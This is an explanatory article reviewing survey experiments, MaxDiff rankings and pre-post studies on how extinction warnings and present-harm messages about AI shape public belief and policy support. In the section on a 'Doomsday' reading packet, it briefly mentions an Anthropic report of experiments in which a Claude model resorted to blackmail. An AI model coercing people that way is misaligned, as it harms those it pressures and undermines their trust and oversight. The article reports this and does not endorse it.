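# Which AI risk messages persuade, backfire or polarize: the experimental evidence

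## How do researchers test messages about AI risk?

Scientists, companies, campaigners and politicians describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in different ways. Some warn of human extinction. Others talk about lost jobs, scams or harm to children, or compare AI with nuclear weapons. Each of these is a frame, a way of describing an issue that stresses some of its features over others. Academic researchers, advocacy groups and pollsters test how these frames affect the people who hear them.

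Much of the argument over frames goes back to one sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." This is an extinction warning, a message that advanced AI could kill all humans or permanently end human control. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The center wrote on its *Statement on AI Risk* page that it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take them seriously.

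Objections came the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that it is not. They granted that progress in AI might raise the chance of a system going rogue and wiping out humanity, but thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a careless or malicious person with AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue system might do, and do it sooner. They also distrusted the company heads who signed, because these signatories were well placed to gain power from the technology and had proposed rules that would entrench that power. The ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* said that talk of disaster draws the public's attention away from the present.

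Other writers saw no need to choose between extreme harms from AI and present harms, which are those that AI already causes, or that people expect it to cause soon, in daily life. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They added a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both kinds of harm.

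The two camps disagree about how audiences respond to messages about AI risk, and surveys can help answer that. They can test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about scams and job loss, and whether it makes them want anything from their government. Surveys can't settle whether AI might kill everyone or which risk deserves money first.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that the 2023 statement won a great deal of attention without mobilizing the public. They noted that few people ever searched the web for "AI extinction", and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI. This is weak evidence about the statement's effect, because nobody knows how many people would have searched without it. The Center's stated aims also concerned open discussion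 and common knowledge, which search counts hardly measure. To find out what a message does, researchers need to compare people who received it with similar people who did not.

### What a message can change

By late 2026 most Americans were already uneasy about AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll, also from September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

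In a third poll, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October about the issues that mattered most to their vote in the midterm elections. Here, by contrast, only 35% included AI, while 85% included the economy and 64% the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

These findings fit together once one separates the things a message might change:

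- **Belief in a risk:** whether someone thinks extinction, or mass unemployment, could really happen.
- **Worry:** how much the prospect troubles them. A person can think a disaster possible and lose no sleep over it.
- **Salience:** how important they think the issue is compared with other issues.
- **Policy support:** whether they favor a given law or rule.
- **Intention to act:** whether they say they would sign a petition, call a legislator or change their vote.
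- **Action:** whether they do it.

In their review of the polling, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it, and point out that neither translates directly into what they do. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI, from studies between 2014 and 2023, they found that the vast majority were about what people think. A campaigner who wants people to call Congress will therefore find much more data on beliefs than on actions of that kind.

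High initial support also limits how much a message can increase it. If 86% of people already support safety standards, a message can add at most 14 percentage points, and some of the remaining 14% are firm opponents. The same message has far more room to raise the issue's salience. A small effect on policy support may therefore mean only that most of the audience already agreed.

Wording and timing also affect the figures. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future. Quinnipiac's 73% is 12 points higher, but that doesn't necessarily mean concern rose, because being "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat is easier to agree to, and Quinnipiac's poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. Responses also varied with the question within the Quinnipiac poll. When respondents had to choose,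 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, which is close to the order of priority that Lazar and colleagues had proposed.

### Survey experiments and pre-post studies

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign the message each respondent sees. Suppose they recruit 2,000 adults. Half read an extinction warning, and the other half, the control group, read an unrelated text of the same length. Everyone then answers the same questions. If 66% of the first group and 60% of the control group support mandatory safety testing, the treatment effect is 6 percentage points. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, party and earlier opinions, apart from chance differences. The usual 95% confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from those differences, and here it runs from about 2 to 10 points.

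This is the best of the common designs for showing that a message caused a change, but it shows the effect only under the conditions of the test. Respondents have to read text they might otherwise scroll past, and nobody argues against it. They usually answer within minutes, so the result doesn't show whether the change lasts into the next month unless the researcher surveys them again.

The choice of comparison also matters. An experiment that gives half the sample a message about extinction and the other half a message about jobs, with no control group, can show which message did better but not whether either worked better than no message. And if only the extinction message quotes a Nobel laureate, any difference could come from the quote rather than the topic.

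A pre-post study asks the same people before and after a message, often without a control group. It is cheap to run and shows whose answers changed. But answers can also change because people think harder the second time or because the news changes between the two rounds. Suppose support rises from 58% to 66% after a video, while in a control group that never saw the video it rises from 58% to 61% just from answering twice. The video's effect would then be 5 points, but a study without the control group would put it at 8. Researchers can combine the benefits of a pre-post study and a randomized experiment by questioning everyone beforehand and then randomly choosing who sees the message.

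### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

Campaigners often start with a long list of draft messages and need to decide which to drop. Testing each one against a control group takes thousands of respondents. Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) is a ranking method that needs fewer respondents, who repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets. This forces a choice from people who would otherwise rate every message "very convincing".

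Here is an example with made-up numbers. A pollster has 18 messages and 600 respondents. Each respondent answers 15 questions, and each question displays 4 of the messages, so a respondent sees 60 messages in all, counting repeats. That makes 36,000 showings across the sample. If the software spreads them evenly, each message appears 2,000 times. The simplest score is:

score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

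Scores range from −1 for a message that lost every time to +1 for one that won every time. The table shows three of the 18 messages. Its last column gives each message's effect on support for safety testing, which MaxDiff does not measure. Those figures come from a separate survey experiment, which is also imaginary.

| Message | Shown | Best | Worst | MaxDiff score | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
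| Chatbots can harm children | 2,000 | 900 | 200 | +0.35 | +2 points |
| AI will take jobs | 2,000 | 700 | 300 | +0.20 | +4 points |
| AI could cause human extinction | 2,000 | 200 | 900 | −0.35 | +6 points |

Extinction has the lowest MaxDiff score of the 18 messages, (200 − 900) / 2,000 = −0.35, but in the experiment it raised support by 6 points, more than either of the other two messages tested. A pollster who had only the MaxDiff scores would probably advise the campaign to drop the extinction message.

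Every question yields exactly one "best" and one "worst", so 600 respondents answering 15 questions produce 9,000 of each. These cancel out when all 18 scores are added, so the average is always zero. Whether all 18 messages were highly persuasive or all were useless, the average would still be zero and, barring ties, one message would come last. Many analysts use a statistical model instead of a simple count, but their scores are relative too. A message's score also depends on which other messages are tested, so adding five weak drafts would make the rest look better.

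The two columns can also disagree because MaxDiff records which message people find compelling, and people tend to find compelling what they already believe. Nearly everyone wants to protect children, so a message about children may win many comparisons but change few minds. A more unusual claim may annoy most readers and still give some of them a new reason to support a law. The columns may also agree, and a draft that most people pick as worst could well be bad. Ranking is a sensible way to cut 18 drafts to four, but those four then need to be tested against a control group.

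### Dial tests

In a dial test, focus group members watch a speech or an advertisement and turn a dial from moment to moment to show approval or disapproval. Software averages the dial readings into a line that runs along with the video, often with separate lines for Democrats and Republicans. Afterwards, a moderator asks the group about the peaks and dips. The research firm Engagious has used the method on AI.

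A dial test may show the phrase at which an audience turned against a two-minute video, while a survey experiment may show only that the video failed. But a focus group is small and does not represent the country, and once the discussion starts, one confident participant can sway the rest. The dial also measures liking, not persuasion. Viewers may turn it down because it is unpleasant to hear that a machine might kill their family, even as they come to believe it, or turn it up for a speaker they have always liked and learn nothing.

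### What can go wrong

People in a study often try to work out its purpose, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants. The resulting change in answers is called a demand effect. For example, respondents who read three paragraphs about killer AI and are then asked "How worried are you about AI?" can easily guess the hoped-for answer. Pre-post studies are especially prone to this effect because they ask the same question before and after the message. Random assignment does not remove it, because only one group sees the message that hints at the study's purpose. Researchers can disguise the purpose or ask the questions in a later survey that looks unconnected. The best option is to measure something that requires effort or money from the respondent, such as a donation.

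Researchers who test many messages can also mistake chance results for real effects. Suppose a team tests 18 messages on five outcomes each, for a total of 90 comparisons. A comparison usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Even if none of the messages had any effect, the team should expect four or five significant results, and it could write a paper about only those. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by filing a public, dated plan that names their main outcome and analysis before they collect data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper and see whether the researchers switched to a more favorable outcome afterwards. A preregistered study may still have a poor control group or badly written messages.

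The opposite mistake is to read "not significant" as "no effect". In the earlier experiment, support was 66% in one group and 60% in the other. With 1,000 people per group, the interval for that 6-point difference ran from about 2 to 10 points. With 200 per group, it would run from about −3 to +15, which includes zero, so the result would not be significant. The message would be just as effective, but the study would be too small to distinguish its effect from zero. To conclude that a message has almost no effect, a researcher needs a narrow interval around zero. With 10,000 people per group and no difference between them, the interval would extend about 1.4 points either way, which would rule out any effect large enough to interest most campaigns.

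A message can fail by having no effect or by backfiring, which means moving people away from the view it argues for. People often confuse the two. If 60% of the control group supports safety testing but only 54% of those who read a plea for it do, the message backfired, provided the interval for the difference excludes zero. A low rank in MaxDiff or a negative reaction from a focus group does not count as a backfire.

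A message polarizes when it widens the gap between groups, usually supporters of different parties. Suppose a message raises support from 70% to 78% among Democrats and from 50% to 52% among Republicans. It has persuaded people in both parties and backfired in neither, but it has also polarized them, because the gap has grown from 20 points to 26. If it had raised support by 5 points in both parties, the existing 20-point gap would not have changed, and the message would not have had a polarizing effect.

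A gap between political groups can also widen over time without any one message causing it. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Extinction warnings may have contributed, but so may the change of president or other events in those years.

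Polarizing effects are also hard to detect. If each party makes up half of the sample, the interval for the difference between the two parties' treatment effects is about twice as wide as the interval for the overall effect. In an experiment with 2,000 people, the 6-point widening in the example would have an interval from about −2 to +14. A study of that size that reports "no party differences" may have been too small to detect them.

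The sponsor of a message test usually decides which messages to test, who writes them, what counts as success and which results to publish. Trippenbach and colleagues, a team of four, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, are open about wanting to mobilize the public, and they ran their own message test with 1,063 respondents. Such an aim does not make a finding wrong, and campaigners have good reason to want accurate results, since a bad slogan wastes their money. But someone who already thinks extinction talk is a mistake may unintentionally write a dull paragraph about extinction and a moving one about children. The Center for AI Safety had the opposite interest, and its press release described "growing public sentiment" but cited only a single poll, which cannot show growth. Dreksler and colleagues add that surveys from outside universities often use less careful methods. Readers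 can judge a sponsored test much better when the sponsor has published the full text of every message and all the results, including those for messages that did poorly.

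## Do warnings of human extinction change what people believe?

Extinction warnings make people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The best evidence comes from three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The shift was small but unlikely to be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi also tested the complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and found little sign of it.

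Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 1 on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could join more than one study. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, though that does not make them representative of either country.

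Each study randomly assigned respondents to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about the harm AI does to society now, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so the three sets should have been about equally well written. Because the control group read nothing, part of any difference between it and the other groups could come from reading about AI at all, rather than from what the headlines said.

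Respondents in Study 1 rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question may mix the chance of a disaster with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions, which they call capability, likelihood and impact.

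### A small rise in belief

In Study 1, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. In Study 3, with new respondents, the difference was 0.25 points. Both results stayed significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 across the three studies). The evidence was weaker when Study 3 respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was 0.31 points, and its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone) rose from 0.04 to 0.25 after the adjustment, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

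A scale from 1 to 5 has four steps, so 0.28 points is 7% of its length. The average would rise by that much if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were. On the longer scale, 0.31 points is only about 3%. Researchers also commonly compare effects with the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The article doesn't report one, but if it were 1.2 points on the shorter scale, a plausible figure, the effect would be a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, which social scientists usually call small. Five headlines still produced a measurable change, and people who follow the news may see many more, though the effects may not simply add up.

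The capability question also sets a fairly low bar. A reader can decide that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking that it will.

Even people who had just read about extinction remained more concerned about present harms. In Study 3, respondents rated existential risks well below both immediate harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them and how likely they were. But they rated all three about the same on impact, which is odd, because one would expect human extinction to rate higher than misinformation. Perhaps people called anything serious "significant", or could not set aside their doubts about extinction when asked to judge its impact "if it were to occur". The impact question seems too crude to separate degrees of severity, and it produced the only result that favors critics of extinction warnings.

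### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi call the critics' claim the "distraction hypothesis". If it is right, people who read extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows all seven comparisons, with a plus sign where the extinction group gave the higher rating.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
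|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences go against the hypothesis, although only the first is significant after adjustment. In Study 1, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing ordinary harms too. We would expect this if the headlines gave readers a darker view of AI in general.

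The exception is in Study 2, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, so close to the 0.05 cutoff that it is a weak reason to doubt the result. A stronger reason is that Hoes and Gilardi asked the impact question again in Study 3, with a larger sample, and the difference was +0.11. The gap between the studies might be due to chance, or partly to nationality, since half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American.

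Study 3 is fairly good evidence that extinction headlines did not distract its respondents from present harms to any degree that matters. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published differences and p-values, run from about −0.2 to +0.4 for impact (how serious people think present harms would be), −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood and −0.1 to +0.4 for capability. On the study's scale from 1 to 10, these rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. Adding Study 2 leaves more doubt about impact. The simple average of the two impact results is about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05, so a slight drop is still possible but a large one is not.

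The experiments test only whether extinction warnings distract survey respondents from current harms. A respondent can give high ratings to both extinction and biased hiring software, but editors have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes critics' complaint that the extinction debate has drawn the time and money of regulators, academics and funders away from current harms. Surveys of the public can't settle whether that has happened. In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks against each other, which comes closer to a forced choice, but their conclusion depends on the separate ratings.

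Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does. In the university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that debating long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does. The ratings also have no bearing on the separate complaint by Trippenbach and colleagues that extinction warnings have not mobilized the public in any lasting way, because people can worry about a risk without acting on it.

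### A longer warning

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read, rather than five headlines. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found that it makes little difference. To check that their questions could detect a change, they added a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and an Anthropic report on experiments in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. The respondents were Americans recruited through Prolific, who took part between January and May 2026. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 97 people in the Doomsday group.

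They analyzed this group as a pre-post study. But they also say they assigned people to packets at random, and four other groups read neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems, so those groups can serve as a rough control. All three questions in the table use five-point scales.

| What respondents rated | Change, Doomsday packet | Change, four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
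| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first two results are clear. After reading the extinction warnings, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, while people who read the neutral packets moved slightly in the opposite direction. Campaigners who want mandatory testing may not welcome the second change, because the warning seems to have made testing somewhat less credible.

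Doomsday readers agreed less afterwards that humans might lose control, but this was not a backfire, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, and the later ones were harder to agree with. One earlier statement was that people may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions, while one later statement was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in all five groups and fell least among the Doomsday readers. They finished 0.19 to 0.26 points higher than people who read about language models, and 0.58 to 0.63 points higher than those who read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues call the change within the Doomsday group inconclusive, which is right for a pre-post comparison. The comparison between groups suggests that the Doomsday packet did raise belief in loss of control, though 97 readers are too few to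 say by how much.

The Doomsday readers' average answer on whether AI will replace human workers was the same before and after reading, and the statistical test favored "no change" by about seven to one. A frightening text about AI does not seem to worsen every opinion people hold about the technology.

### Tests without a control group

The larger numbers that circulate among campaigners come from studies without control groups. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants more public awareness of threats to humanity, ran the earliest of these in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. According to its *Paper Summary*, it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults and gave each of them one article or video, such as a clip of Elon Musk or a short explainer from Vox. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within the next century,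 both before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by about 5 points more than articles did.

The group also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. After seeing the article or video, on average 40% mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up the list. The summary counts every other response as no effect, even dropping AI or moving it down, so we can't tell from the 40% whether a message backfired with some people. Any falls in people's probability estimates, however, would lower the average estimate.

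In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimate rose most after an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that the only safe course is to shut AI development down. Policy views also changed. In a second post, the Observatory reported that the share answering "yes" to a six-month pause in training the most powerful models rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government-imposed pause, if the companies did not pause voluntarily, rose from 22% to 35%, although support for the six-month pause fell after one Fox News item.

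Only 50 people saw each item, so that fall and the ranking of the outlets are weak evidence. After seeing the CNN item, for example, 54% supported a pause, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 68%. The samples were also not representative of the public. A reader who commented on the Existential Risk Observatory's first summary pointed out that Prolific's users are quite liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

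*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a newer study of this kind, surveyed the audience at the start and end of an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. Soares was therefore a co-author of the study of his own talk. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

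The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges rather than naming a number, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. That can happen when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

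Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their average rise was 12 points, compared with 10 points for the 31 people with moderate familiarity and 3 points for the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but that group is too small to mean much. The newcomers did not start out noticeably more skeptical than the rest, so a lower starting point does not explain their larger rise. The most likely explanation is that the others already knew the arguments. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end, when people who had just changed their minds might have decided they had known little beforehand. The pattern fits an experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and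 P(doom)? (2025)*, in which AI experts who read articles about AI safety became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance.

If warnings change beliefs mainly when people first hear them, the effects found in 2023 and 2024 may be hard to repeat, because fewer people are now new to the idea. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, drew over 110 million views in September 2026. It accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Another five headlines may have little effect on someone who followed that episode, or they may have more effect than before if people now find such warnings more credible. Experiments from 2024 cannot show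 which is true.

In a small pilot, *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. The pilot had no control group and did not measure concern beforehand. Instead, Wilson asked people whether the reading had affected their concern, offering one answer for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for degrees of "more concerned". Someone answering at random would therefore have reported greater concern 60% of the time. A story about humans gradually losing control to AI scored highest, but with only 25 readers per text, the differences were not significant.

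### Why these shifts look larger

Much of the contrast with the Zurich experiments disappears when each average shift is expressed as a share of the full length of its scale, as in the table.

| What people saw | Compared with | Average shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines, February 2024 | A control group | 0.28 on 1–5 | 7% |
| Five headlines, June 2024 | A control group | 0.25 on 1–5 | 6% |
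| Five headlines, June 2024 | A control group | 0.31 on 1–10 | 3% |
| One article or video, December 2022 | Their own earlier answers | 6.8 on 0–100 | 7% |
| One article or video, April 2023 | Their own earlier answers | about 4 to 11 on 0–100 | 4% to 11% |
| Harvard book event, March 2026 | Their own earlier answers | 6.4 on 0–100 | 6% |

The match is rough, since these scales measure different things. A rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is a relative increase of about 50%, while a rise from 50.5% to 56.9% is an increase of about 13%. But nothing here suggests that an hour with Soares moved the average listener much further than five headlines moved the average reader. The uncontrolled studies sound more impressive partly because of which figures are quoted. The Harvard result is usually given as a median, and Wilson's 79% is the share of people who reported any change, not a measure of how far they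 moved.

The studies also differed in how much people heard, read or watched. People at Harvard listened for an hour, and the Existential Risk Observatory's participants read or watched a whole item, which would probably have a bigger effect than reading headlines. The Observatory saw larger changes after longer articles, though with exceptions and from only a handful of items.

The audience was also self-selected. People who choose to hear the author of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably willing to take the argument seriously. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with earlier surveys that used the same wording, in which 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Self-selection can also make the shift smaller, because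 an audience that already agrees has little room to move on that question. Agreement at Harvard rose only to 96%, although the share agreeing strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

The most awkward problem is demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the researchers want. At Harvard and in the Observatory's studies, people gave an estimate, were given a case for a higher one and then answered the same question again, so they could easily tell that the second number was supposed to be higher. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure and note that anonymous polling reduces it but cannot remove it. Wilson gave his participants an even plainer hint by asking them directly whether his text had worked. People are also poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and someone who was already worried may answer "more concerned" just to express that concern. In the Zurich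 experiments, respondents saw headlines and then rated a list that included harms and benefits, without having answered earlier. Those who read the extinction headlines could still guess what the headlines were meant to do, so demand effects may account for some of their 0.28 points too.

The Observatory had no control group, so we don't know how much of its 6.8-point shift would have remained with one, though it could be most of it. The randomized experiments found shifts of similar size, which makes a real effect quite plausible, but the uncontrolled figures still don't measure a treatment effect.

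### Belief without priority

Convincing people that AI is more dangerous may not make it a higher priority for them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not prioritize the issue (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

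Research on extinction from any cause suggests why a small shift in belief might not matter much. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but people said it would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change how much priority they gave it. A warning that adds 6 or 7 points to a low estimate would leave most people well short of that threshold. The voters in Jain's poll who already think extinction likely have presumably passed it, and they still rank other issues higher.

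## Do present harms move people more than extinction?

If people can believe that AI may end humanity and still put other issues first, campaigners might do better to talk about harms closer to home, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. When Americans have to choose between messages, they prefer those about jobs and children to those about extinction. It is harder to say whether those messages also do more to change beliefs, votes or behavior, because the tests behind the recommendation mostly didn't measure such changes.

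### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (their term for the extinction theme), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length so that length would not affect the ranking. They ranked the messages with MaxDiff, using 15 questions of four messages each. The respondents came from five online panels, and the team weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

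Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, and messages about weapons did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so wording seemed to matter least for that theme. For both jobs and children, messages that named a risk did better than messages that told a story or appealed to what other people think.

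The ranking of themes varied between groups. Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. People aged 65 and above with adult children showed the strongest interest in jobs and children. Women responded more than men to messages about children, and even people without children ranked that theme second.

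Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results contradict the claim in the article's own abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The study had about 1,000 respondents, so each age group probably had fewer than 200 people, and small differences in rank between groups may be due to chance.

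In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about job loss could therefore rank first but lead people to retrain rather than contact their legislator. When discussing children, participants repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press linked to chatbots. Each case involves a product and a company that a law could restrict, which may make it easier for people to connect the harm with politics, although the focus groups did not test that.

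### Is extinction "not an effective theme"?

In a test by Trippenbach and colleagues in October 2025, most groups of Americans thought that three particular messages about extinction would move them less than three about jobs. That finding is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough to rank these 18 messages fairly reliably. The main weakness is that three messages are a small sample of what one could say about extinction. The mental health theme shows how much a single message can matter. In one of its three messages, the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, mental health averaged zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as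 best about as often as worst. A clumsy sentence could have lowered extinction's average in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme matters more than how a message presents it, but they acknowledge that they could compare only a few of the possible messages.

The result for weapons also fits poorly with the explanation Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and hardly any Americans have lived through an attack with one, yet messages about them came third. Trippenbach and colleagues think worry about global security raised the score. They might add that people at least know what such weapons do, since they make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war whose viewers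 had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Respondents may instead accept talk of catastrophe but doubt that AI would cause one by itself. The ranking doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

An average can also mislead a campaign that needs only a small number of committed people. Suppose an extinction message would bring 5% of its audience to a protest and put off everyone else, while a message about children would please nearly everyone but bring only 1%. MaxDiff would rank the message about children far higher, even though the extinction message would bring more protesters.

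Trippenbach and colleagues identify two groups as especially likely to take civic action: educated, politically active AI users who fear for their own jobs, and "World Guardians", who are somewhat older and more affluent and worry about society at large. They identified both groups in an earlier survey, conducted in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries, so the October ranking does not show which messages appeal to either group. World Guardians feel that their own jobs are fairly safe, and 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in warfare, so the top-ranked theme might be a poor fit for them.

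What people say would move them also differs from what they do. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on a subject unrelated to AI in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*. They randomly assigned about 3,500 British adults to read one of five arguments for the right to protest or an unrelated text. All five arguments improved attitudes to protest rights, and three made people more willing to act. Only one raised the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament, by 2 percentage points. The argument that improved attitudes most, about companies using the courts against protesters, had no detectable effect on clicks, so choosing a message by attitudes alone would have meant choosing the wrong one for getting signatures.

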